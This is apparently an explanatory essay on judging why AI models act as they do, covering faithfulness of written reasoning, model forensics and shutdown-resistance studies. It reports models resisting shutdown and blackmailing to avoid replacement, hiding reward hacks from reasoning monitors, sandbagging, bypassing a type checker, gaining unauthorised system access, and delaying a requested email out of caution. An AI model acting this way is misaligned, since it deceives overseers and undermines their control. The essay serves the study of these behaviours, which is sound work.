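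Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer. They invented names for logical operations, such as ZENT, which gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each problem defined an operation, which the model had to apply several times in a row. When it had to apply the operation seven times, Claude answered 31 of 450 problems incorrectly. In all 31, every written step was correct, but the final answer was the opposite of the last step's result.

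In a separate run of 300 problems with seven applications, Claude made 34 mistakes, each time working out "true" and then answering "false". When a prompt made it look up every step in the operation's table, it made no mistakes on 300 problems. When shown its 31 earlier wrong responses in new conversations, Claude read the correct final value from every one. The reasoning suggests a fault in reporting the result, which a small change to the prompt fixed. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the model could not do the logic and train it on more logic problems.

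Whether these failures were unlucky again depends on which cases count as similar. The model was right on about 93 percent of all the problems with seven applications, but on one operation in the second run it was wrong on 15 of 50. Someone whose system relies on that operation should treat the failure as a defect, however good the reasoning looks.

### What graders miss

Process evaluation depends on its graders, and automatic graders miss many flawed steps. Gull and colleagues asked engineers to label the steps in 300 responses from models outside the main test. Their automatic checks, which included a language model as judge, found only 36% of the flawed steps that the engineers had marked in responses with correct answers. In another test, they planted 60 misstated rules in responses with correct answers. The checks that used only calculation found none, and four language models each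 found at most about a third.

A wrong rule is hard to catch when the numbers that follow are right, but arithmetic errors are easier to catch. When the program flagged a calculation as not following from its own numbers, an engineer agreed in 171 of 189 cases. A flag is good evidence of an arithmetic error, but a response with no flags may still contain a serious mistake.

Milestones can also make good reasoning look incomplete, because a model that takes a different valid route may never calculate a quantity that appears in the reference solution. Gull and colleagues therefore treat the milestone count as a measure of how closely a model followed that solution.

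Ren and colleagues tested their shortcut detector on 300 solutions that experts had already labelled. The experts found shortcuts in 35.2 percent of the solutions and the detector found them in 32.4 percent. These totals are close because the detector's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. It caught only 61 percent of the experts' cases, so about a third of the solutions it flagged must have been ones that the experts considered clean. The detector is useful for estimating how common shortcuts are, but it misclassified about one in four solutions.

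Human graders are better, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. In Beger and colleagues' study, pairs of graders gave the same label to 84.8 percent of a sample of rules. Language models used as graders also tend to be more lenient once they know the answer is correct.

### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

The main objection to process evaluation is that a model's written reasoning may not describe what produced its answer. A grader would then be judging text that had little to do with the outcome. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. A model may write reasons to justify an answer already fixed, or it may write steps that look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer.

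Researchers often test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added remark, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, note that earlier experiments of this kind often found such omissions.

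A hint experiment can show that a model's stated reasoning is incomplete, but not that it is faithful, because a model that mentions the professor's remark may still misstate how much the remark affected its answer. Answers also vary by chance, which makes it hard to tell whether the hint caused a particular one. If a model chooses B in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 50 of 100 runs with it, the hint probably accounts for about 30 of the 50 B answers, but we can't tell which ones.

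Hints are also artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. The researchers suspect that these models had a hidden preference for "yes" or "no" and that the arguments justified it afterwards. Models in commercial use contradicted themselves in this way at rates of up to 13 percent, but the rate was only 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. These low rates cover only unfaithfulness that leads a model to contradict itself, so the test would miss a model that used a bad reason consistently.

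Another test, described in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), is to stop a model's reasoning after each sentence and ask for the answer immediately. If the answer already matches the final one, the remaining sentences probably did not help to produce it. The reasoning could still be faithful, because a model could settle on an answer early and then accurately explain why.

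In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a method called MATCHA. They fixed the model's answer, had it generate reasoning for that answer, and made tiny changes to the question to test whether the reasoning stayed sound. Models often kept the correct answer while their reasoning became inconsistent or nonsensical, more so on commonsense and multi-step questions than on logic questions. If an answer stays the same when the reasoning for it fails, it probably did not depend on that reasoning. However, the researchers chose the changes to cause failures, and the model already had the answer when it wrote its reasoning. The result is therefore stronger evidence about explanations written after an answer than about reasoning written to reach one.

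Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the internal activity of nine openly available models to estimate, at each reasoning step, whether the model had already settled on the correct answer. They compared this with whether the text had reached that answer yet. The two agreed on 61.9 percent of steps. In 58 percent of the mismatches they detected, the internal estimate had stopped changing but the model was still writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps made almost no difference to accuracy.

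The agreement varied more with the task than with the model. It reached 91 percent for one model on a set of formal logic problems and fell to 4 percent for another on a planning task. The measure also covers only the point at which an answer forms, so a model that settles on the answer early, then accurately explains its method for ten sentences before stating it, would score badly.

Training gives little reason to expect more faithful reasoning. Developers commonly reward reasoning models for correct final answers, and a model can earn that reward whether or not its text accurately describes how it reached the answer. NYU's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* quotes Pavel Izmailov, a professor there who also works with Anthropic, on whether current training methods encourage faithful reasoning: "I would say the chances are not very high." Recent models also show less of their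 reasoning than earlier ones did.

### When training penalises the reasoning

Judging a model's reasoning can make it less faithful if the judgments feed back into training. Google reported an accidental example in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out its approach to safety. In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for reward hacks had also been acting on the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

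Over the run, features of the model's solutions that are associated with these shortcuts became 26 percent more common, while open discussion of the shortcuts fell by 61 percent, according to the passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

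Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. But this is one comparison between small runs, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a full training run. Google says it avoids training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning.

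### What unfaithful reasoning can still show

Defenders of process evaluation can accept most of this evidence and still find the reasoning worth reading. Sometimes faithfulness does not matter. If a model writes out a valid proof, the theorem is true, even if the model guessed the result before working out the proof. Similarly, the owner can check a diagnosis of the invoicing bug against the code, however the agent reached it. Faithfulness matters when the owner wants to know whether the agent will find the next bug, because that depends on what the agent actually did.

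Written reasoning can also improve a model's answers without accurately reporting how the model reached them. Li and colleagues found that reasoning before answering tended to improve accuracy most in the settings where the text and the internal estimate agreed least. One possible explanation is that the early steps produce the improvement and the later ones are padding. On hard tasks, a model may need the text. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the new model can often evade monitors that read its reasoning, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does.

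Incomplete reasoning is still evidence, and it is stronger evidence when it contains an admission. Suppose one solution in ten is a shortcut, and the reasoning mentions a shortcut only when the model took one. Any mention then proves that the solution is a shortcut. If shortcuts went unmentioned as often as they did at the start of Google's run, a solution with no mention would have about a 1.2 percent chance of being a shortcut. At the rate from the end of the run, the chance would be about 3.9 percent. Finding no mention would still lower the owner's suspicion from 10 percent, but the remaining risk would be about three times as high as at the start.

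This calculation requires knowing how often the model takes a shortcut without mentioning it, which cannot be determined from the reasoning alone. Google could estimate that rate only by comparing the reasoning with signs of shortcuts in the solutions. In a single case, a reader can use the stated reasoning to form hypotheses about the cause and check them by other means.

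## The view that only experiments show why a system acted

On the experimental view, a model's stated reasoning can suggest why it acted, but only a counterfactual test can confirm that explanation. For the invoicing agent, that means comparing many runs with and without the quoted invoice.

People who hold this view are mostly interested in alarming behaviour, because the right response depends on the cause. Suppose a coding agent deletes the code that monitors it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a guide to investigating such events, points out that the agent may only have been trying to make a program run faster. In that case, a filter that asks a person to approve every deletion would solve the problem, but an agent that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

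### One action, many motives

Researchers call this kind of inquiry model forensics. Its central question is whether the system caused harm without realising it, which would be a mistake, or knowingly acted against the user's wishes, which would be misalignment.

The same guide collects ten cases in which further investigation found an innocent explanation. In one, Anthropic planted false and defamatory stories about itself in the search results that Claude Opus 4.5 received, and the model made up other results instead of reporting them. This looked like deception, but Anthropic found that the model had taken the planted text for an outsider's attempt to manipulate it, and it had been trained to ignore such attempts. In another case, Gemini 3 Pro broke an instruction to use only one tool, but the tool was faulty, and the model obeyed once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

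The guide's cases were chosen to show that innocent explanations are possible, so they cannot show how common such explanations are. A closer look can also make an incident seem worse. In 2026 Anthropic investigated several incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It first reported that the models had believed the systems were simulated, because they had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. It later withdrew that explanation, partly because of experiments in which it edited the evidence in the transcripts and reran them. Clearer evidence that the setting was real did not meaningfully change one model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped during the original incident after realising that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its good behaviour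 may have been a lucky success.

### From a hypothesis to a test

*Model Incrimination*, which tries out forensic methods in six test environments, uses a two-step protocol. The investigator reads the system's stated reasoning to collect hypotheses, then tests them by changing the prompt or the environment. The reasoning does not have to be faithful for this purpose, since a wrong hypothesis should fail its test. Reasoning that omits the true cause is more of a problem, because the investigator may never think to test that cause.

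Suppose the invoicing agent deletes a failing test before submitting its patch. The bug report included a request to "leave the tests tidy", and the agent wrote in its reasoning that the test looked old and that the repair would take a long time. Each of these remarks suggests a motive, and if that motive led to the deletion, a particular change should make deletions rarer.

| Possible motive | Change that should make deletions rarer |
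|---|---|
| The agent took the request for tidiness as permission | Remove the request |
| It believed the test was out of date | State that the test is current |
| It was avoiding a long repair | Make the repair shorter |

A change is useful when the possible motives would lead to different results. Shortening the repair should make little difference to an agent that believed the test was out of date. Telling the agent that the test is current is less useful, because it also makes the owner's wishes clearer and might deter an agent with any of the three motives.

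The investigator also needs enough runs to distinguish a real effect from chance. If deletions fall from 13 in 100 runs to 5 in 100, the margin of error on the difference is about eight percentage points, so the whole fall could be chance. Rerunning a long task that many times takes a lot of computing time. The investigator can save effort by restarting the agent from different points in the original run to find the step after which the deletion became likely, then testing only what happened around that step.

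Nobody can look up a model's true motive unless researchers planted it in advance, so *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments, meaning experiments that don't share a weakness. Five reworded prompts that all make the owner's wishes clearer are little more than one test. Agreement between a reworded prompt, a shorter repair and a question put to the model in a separate conversation would be much stronger evidence.

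*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses "motive" for any simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across many situations. It defines the word this way because one part of a model may drive an action while another represents it as wrong, and neither need resemble a human wish. A claim about motive is then a claim about what the model would do in other situations, which experiments can check.

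Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, judge explanations by the same standard. Their automated system looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, then runs five to 15 experiments on each oddity, changing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, the proposed explanation for a coding error was that the names of a function's inputs had misled the model. A good explanation should predict what happens when the inputs are renamed. They measured each rate over 30 responses, which is enough to detect large effects but leaves a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points either way. They use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, not the written explanations.

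To rerun an incident, the investigator also needs the full exchange of messages and a copy of the files as they stood at the time. If the agent used a live website that has since changed, an exact rerun is impossible, and a simulated website may differ from the original.

### Kimi K2 Thinking's workaround

A case of apparent laziness shows how the protocol works. Researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a small programming job. It had to set up a type checker, a program that looks for places where code uses the wrong kind of data, to run before every commit (a saved change to the project), and then commit one new file. The existing code was full of type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. The model could fix all the errors or bypass the checker, which the instructions did not allow. It bypassed the checker in 13 percent of runs.

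The model's reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". This suggested that it was avoiding effort, but it might instead have misunderstood the job, thinking it was not supposed to touch the old errors. The researchers tested a prediction from each hypothesis. If the model was avoiding effort, it should use workarounds steadily less often as the number of errors fell, and it did. If it had misunderstood the job, it should sometimes advise against fixing the errors when asked what someone else should do in that situation, but it never did.

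These two results are consistent with each other and do not share an obvious weakness. The gradual decline is particularly informative because a misunderstanding about whether to fix old errors would not normally depend on how many there were. The researchers concluded that the model has a real tendency to prefer less work.

The researchers had more difficulty establishing whether the model knew that its user would object. They reasoned that a model that knew this would try to hide what it had done. They let the model choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad review, which would reveal it. If the model was covering up, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after a workaround than after an honest repair, but they found no such difference.

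Finding no cover-up is weak evidence of innocence. The model may have suspected a test, failed to see that a narrow review would protect it, or been willing to disobey but not to conceal it, as many people are. Suppose the investigator starts with a 50 percent chance that the model knew its user would object. Finding no cover-up lowers that chance to about 9 percent if the review test would expose such a model 90 percent of the time, but only to about 41 percent if the test would expose it 30 percent of the time.

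The researchers did not know how sensitive their test was. They could estimate this with a positive control, a case in which the answer is already known. For example, they could instruct a model to conceal its workaround and check that it then picks the narrow review. They generally advise changing one's mind very little when a prediction fails, unless there is good reason to think the experiment would have worked had the hypothesis been true. That advice helps investigators avoid clearing a guilty model too quickly, but an investigator who discounts every failed prediction could go on suspecting the model indefinitely.

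### Causes that hide one another

Removing one feature at a time can miss a real cause when another feature would have produced the same outcome, as Lewis's test does in the case of the two assassins.

Aditya and Gerson ran into this problem in an earlier set of forensic studies. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking money from investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that the company's main client used its product to watch and target an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in the email, without being asked, in 65 percent of runs. When the researchers replaced the review's contents with routine material, disclosures fell to zero, so something in the review caused them.

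They then removed possible reasons for concern one at a time. Removing the ethical content cut the rate to 35 percent, a drop about three times as large as any other single change produced. The rate fell to about 3 percent only when they removed several reasons together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it lowered the rate once they had removed some of the stronger reasons. An investigator who tried only single changes would have wrongly dismissed the country as irrelevant.

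The model's stated reasons were a poor guide to these effects. They included many motives at once, and ethics was not the most common, although removing the ethical content had the largest effect. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88 percent of runs when writing to the company's board but in only 23 percent when writing to a regulator, who would be better placed to act on an ethical complaint. Concern about people with money at stake was therefore probably part of the cause.

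In a well-known experiment on blackmail, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and finds compromising information that it could use to prevent this. Many people took the resulting blackmail as evidence of a drive for self-preservation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a version of the test by Hopman and colleagues in which the prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied "for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". Removing that instruction cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86 to 18 percent.

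The instruction was clearly a major cause of the high rate. But it did not mention blackmail, and a model with no tendency to protect its goals might have considered the question and done nothing. So the prompt may have created the behaviour or brought out an existing tendency. The remaining 18 percent also needs an explanation. Macar and colleagues found that the sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it went on to blackmail. This makes self-preservation a less likely motive, although a motive could operate without appearing in those sentences.

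Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since made substantial progress against blackmail in the original tests. Their newer scenarios show that comparing runs of the same scenario is another way to tell a mistake from a knowing act. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder conceal a payment to himself from investors, and never wrote that anything was wrong. In another, it recognised that the figures were misleading and refused to send them. The model could therefore recognise the problem, but this does not prove that it did so in the run where it helped.

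### The shutdown dispute

The longest argument about this method concerns models that resist being switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. Some models disabled the shutdown program and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Many readers saw this as evidence that models want to survive.

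Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected a simpler cause. The user had asked the model to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without saying which mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions, running each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
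|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No priority stated, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

A model that looked through the files or tried to hand in its answers early was also counted as not complying, so Gemini's 7 percent compliance rate in the top row does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 percent of runs. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. By the rule of three, the true rate of resistance under those instructions was probably below 0.3 percent for Gemini and 0.6 percent for each of the other two.

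Gemini's reasoning supported the same explanation. In the version with an advance instruction, 89 percent of the non-compliant runs included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Gerson and Aditya use the case to warn other researchers that if clarifying a task's priorities eliminates a behaviour, the behaviour probably came from unclear instructions.

Palisade had meanwhile found that its own clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. In the DeepMind researchers' test, Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs. Palisade then ran a much larger study, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*). Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials (95 percent interval, 96 to 98) despite an explicit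 instruction not to. The strength, clarity and position of the instruction all affected how often models interfered. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) than in the user's message.

The larger study shows that a direct prohibition is not always enough. The models may still have been confused, because an instruction can clearly forbid interference but leave unclear what should happen to the unfinished task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the three most capable models in the study resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials, but most of the other results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also notes that no model had to do significant harm to resist, and it considers the findings weak evidence about what models would do when the shutdown request and the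 reasons for it are both clear.

### Does a clarification reveal the original cause?

DeepMind's argument depends on the inference that if resistance disappears when the instructions become clear, unclear instructions caused it. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, an account of experiments by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls ambiguity "one reasonable explanation" in such cases. It would also be hard to explain why a model with a strong drive to survive would comply fully when it expects to be wiped.

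But a new instruction can stop a behaviour even if the motive behind it remains. Suppose an employee often reads colleagues' private letters and stops when the employer puts up a notice forbidding it. The employee may have thought reading them was allowed, or may have known it was wrong and stopped because the rule was now explicit. Developers train models heavily to follow instructions, so a firm enough instruction might suppress behaviour with almost any cause. If so, the motive would still matter in situations that nobody has written a rule for.

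The same doubt applies to Kimi K2 Thinking, which often copied the answers to a set of practice problems into a prompt it was supposed to improve by honest means. It stopped when the harness made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concludes that the model had shown poor judgment and had not been deliberately gaming the test. But having to answer the question might also have deterred a model that was gaming the test deliberately.

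Clarifications can also change several things at once. Gerson and Aditya tested DeepSeek R1 with a document warning that models scoring above 50 percent in arithmetic would not be released and would have knowledge removed. R1 scored 50 percent or less in 60.5 percent of runs, although it could get nearly everything right. Its reasoning suggested that it had read the document as a request to do badly. After the researchers clarified the document, the figure fell to 4.2 percent. Their edit deleted a confusing sentence, but it also lengthened the document and moved the warning to a list of past changes at the bottom. R1 may have done better because it no longer misunderstood the document or because the warning was easier to overlook. Gerson and Aditya also concluded that o3 had misunderstood, which other researchers disputed.

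A better test leaves the instructions unchanged and removes the supposed motive. DeepMind's last version did this by moving the shutdown to after the maths was finished. A model that valued its survival would still have had as much reason to resist, but all three models complied every time. This is good evidence that they had resisted so that they could finish the task, and the title of Palisade's paper also attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks.

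The two sides therefore disagree less about the cause than about how much to worry. If models resist shutdown only to finish a user's task, users may be able to prevent this by stating their priorities. But almost any task is harder to finish after a shutdown, so a model that pursues its tasks persistently could resist in many situations even if survival isn't one of its goals.

A clarification is easier to interpret when it doesn't change the behaviour. Anthropic's model kept behaving the same way after the company made it clearer that the setting was real, which counts against the idea that it was simply confused.

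### Measuring many causes at once

Studies of a single scenario do not show whether a cause matters in other scenarios. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues tried to find out in *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute. They built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended switching the model off. They varied 12 factors independently and at random, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

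Six of the factors were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system that pursues its own goals. They included giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with the company's, threatening to replace the model, and having a person check its actions. The other six should not affect such a system's incentives. They included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, and instructions to act independently or consult people.

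To separate the factors' effects, the researchers used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors change the probability of an event. Their model was

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂))

where *b* sets the starting rate for a given model and environment, and each *c* is the contribution of one factor at its current setting. Contributions add up inside the exponent, so each factor multiplies the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio of 1.5 means that a factor multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the starting rate is 10 percent, the odds are 1 to 9, and the factor raises the rate to about 14 percent. Two such factors together raise it to 20 percent. From a starting rate of 50 percent, one factor raises it to 60.

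Each estimate has a 95 percent interval, a range that has a 95 percent probability of containing the true effect if the regression model is right. The main model assumes that factors do not interact, but they did interact in Aditya and Gerson's study. Järviniemi and colleagues did a limited check for interactions with one of the factors and found no significant ones.

Giving the model a goal and creating a conflict each raised the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5, depending on the group of models. Where either factor clearly affected a model in a given environment, it increased the behaviour in 92 percent of cases. Instructions not to misbehave and instructions about independence were also among the four strongest influences. Threats to the model had less consistent effects, which gives little support to self-preservation as a general explanation. Whether an action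 would achieve its aim made only a small difference, although this factor may have been too subtle for the models to notice.

By comparison, the fall from 86 to 18 percent in the blackmail experiment corresponds to an odds ratio of about 28. Järviniemi and colleagues tested almost the same instruction, but instructions about how to reason were not among the four strongest influences across their environments. An instruction can evidently have a much larger effect in one scenario than it has on average.

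The researchers also estimated how much of the explained variation in behaviour came from strategic factors. They measured how much these factors improved the regression's fit when added to an empty model and when added to one that already contained the other six. They then averaged the two improvements and expressed the average as a share of the total. For most models the share was between 30 and 70 percent. This suggests that explanations based only on confusing instructions, or only on goals, will miss a good deal. It does not mean that models are about half strategic, because different factors would have given a different split.

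More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of this effect came from a single environment, in which a busy manager asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models often asked the manager to confirm before sending it, which counted as unsanctioned behaviour because the delay could make the request fail. This may have been ordinary caution. When the researchers left out the four environments whose meaning was most debatable, the effects of goals and goal conflict shrank greatly among the more capable half of the models.

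### Circular analysis

Models rarely misbehaved in the first versions of these environments, so the researchers had to keep changing the environments until the models did. This can lead to circular analysis, a mistake in which the way an investigator finds a case guarantees the result of a later test on it.

In a hypothetical example, a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario in which someone threatens to delete a model, and runs each version 50 times. The model misbehaves in 2 percent of runs whatever the wording, so each version should produce one case on average. There is about an 80 percent chance that at least one version produces three or more. The tester keeps that version, removes the threat, runs it another 50 times and sees one case. The rate would probably have fallen just as far with the threat left in, an effect called regression to the mean, so the drop doesn't show that the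 threat caused the misbehaviour.

Collecting more runs does not fully solve the problem. A scenario that someone has tuned word by word until it produces blackmail may stop producing it after almost any edit. If the edit happens to remove a threat, the investigator will be tempted to conclude that the threat caused the blackmail, even though an unrelated edit might have had the same effect.

When Järviniemi and colleagues changed an environment to produce more misbehaviour, they tested it on random combinations of the 12 factors to avoid tuning it only for cases with a threat or a conflict. They also tested it on randomly chosen models, which makes comparisons between models fairer. They had published their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a method that gave a striking result.

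This protection is incomplete because the random combinations still favoured settings that the researchers expected to cause trouble, such as a goal conflict in 75 percent of runs, so the tuning could still have worked better for those settings. The precautions make comparisons within the study more trustworthy, but they don't make the environments typical of ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues give a similar warning about their own scenarios, which they refined against particular models. A low rate of misbehaviour in another model may only mean that nobody has searched for the version of a scenario that would make it misbehave.

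### How much evidence a claim needs

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the conclusions of many studies of humanlike misbehaviour in models go beyond what their experiments support. They distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate in a certain setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has harmful effects in realistic use, such as misleading people. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires both interventions and tests of other explanations. Gupta and colleagues see the original Palisade result on shutdown resistance as good behavioural evidence that cannot distinguish self-preservation from a habit of finishing tasks.

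Experiments by Gupta and colleagues show why controls matter. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. Gupta and colleagues instead trained a small model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and design, and 5.88 percent of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A similar rate after training on harmful data would therefore not show that the harmful content was responsible. When they rescored one set of answers with different grading models and cut-off points, the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

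One objection is that waiting for causal evidence could be dangerous. Companies and governments have used calls for more research to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels, long after the harm was apparent. If a model might be trying to escape control, a false alarm may do far less harm than a missed warning. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence alone can justify closer monitoring, outside testing and incident reporting. They object only to presenting an uncertain explanation as settled, because repeated exaggeration would make people less likely to believe a real warning.

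This division is sensible, but it gives experiments a smaller role than their strongest supporters want. A developer that finds its agent deleting monitoring code can restrict the agent's permissions before running a counterfactual test. Experiments become necessary when the developer decides whether to restore those permissions, because that depends on whether the repair addressed the cause of the deletions.

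## The view that the cause must be found in the model or its training

Suppose the coding agent once deleted the shop's monitoring code, and its developer retrained it. In every test since, the agent has left that code alone. The agent may have learned not to delete the code, or it may have learned to leave the code alone whenever a prompt looks like a test. These habits would produce the same results in the tests and differ only in cases that nobody has tried, so the developer can't tell which one the agent learned, however many of these tests it passes.

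People who hold the fourth view conclude that a full explanation must name the mechanism inside the model or the training that produced it. An experimenter could reply that the developer should try more varied prompts, but that works only if one of those prompts happens to contain the feature that matters.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built models whose hidden behaviour is hard to find by guessing. They trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Under that condition, for instance, one model stopped warning users about obvious dangers. For each model, they also trained a control to behave well whatever the prompt. They tried ten general methods of drawing out bad behaviour, such as writing the first words of the model's answer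 for it, and collected 100 answers per model with each method. The misbehaving models and the controls gave bad answers at indistinguishable rates.

The researchers then briefly trained both models in each pair on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, but let the training change only 5 percent of the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behaviour then showed it more than its control did. When training could change too many parameters, the gap closed because the controls learned the behaviour too. Because the method depends on what models have already learned, it can separate models that answer alike. However, it requires examples of the suspected behaviour and does not reveal what triggers that behaviour. Kane and colleagues also did not establish how often the method would raise a false alarm.

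### Good results for the wrong reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has the more ambitious aim of using a model's parameters to calculate how often the model will fail, without waiting to see a failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the work, gives its guiding rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles what has been observed.

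The account illustrates this by estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2^30, or about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If 52 of 100 randomly chosen numbers do, the usual estimate is 52 percent, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. ARC's approach starts from 50 percent, because there is no known reason for the split to be uneven, and presumes that checking one number gives no information about the others. The results therefore change the estimate only for the 100 numbers checked, raising the overall figure to 50.0000002 percent. If such an estimate proves badly wrong, the system must contain some structure that the calculation left out, and the researchers have to find it.

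ARC already has a method of this kind that estimates the average output of simple networks with random parameters more efficiently than running them on a sample of inputs. Extending it to large trained models would be valuable because sampling is a poor way to estimate the risk of rare disasters. By the rule of three, showing that a model fails less than once in a billion uses would take about three billion trials without a failure. Even that many trials would provide little evidence about a model that behaves differently when tested.

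A related hope is to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection. If researchers understood how an agent's patches normally pass their tests, they could flag a patch that passed in another way, such as by altering the tests. According to the same account, nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

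Studying a finished model may not be enough to find the cause. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so that no one could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore wants to watch models during training and record each structure as it forms.

### OpenAI's goblins

After ChatGPT began using the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more often, OpenAI searched its training for a cause. Users had complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly familiar with them, and OpenAI investigated. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the model's answers asked for the investigation to cover those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The timing suggested that the new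 model was responsible, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show which of the model's changes caused the increase, and users may also have been asking about different things.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. This was still only a correlation, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may be more likely to discuss fantasy games. The personality's instructions also called for playful language, which OpenAI considered a partial explanation.

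OpenAI then looked at the training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with those words. Because the answers were to the same task, the topic can't explain the difference. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured the playful style rather than the word. Either way, it would have made goblins more common, because rewarding an answer reinforces everything in it.

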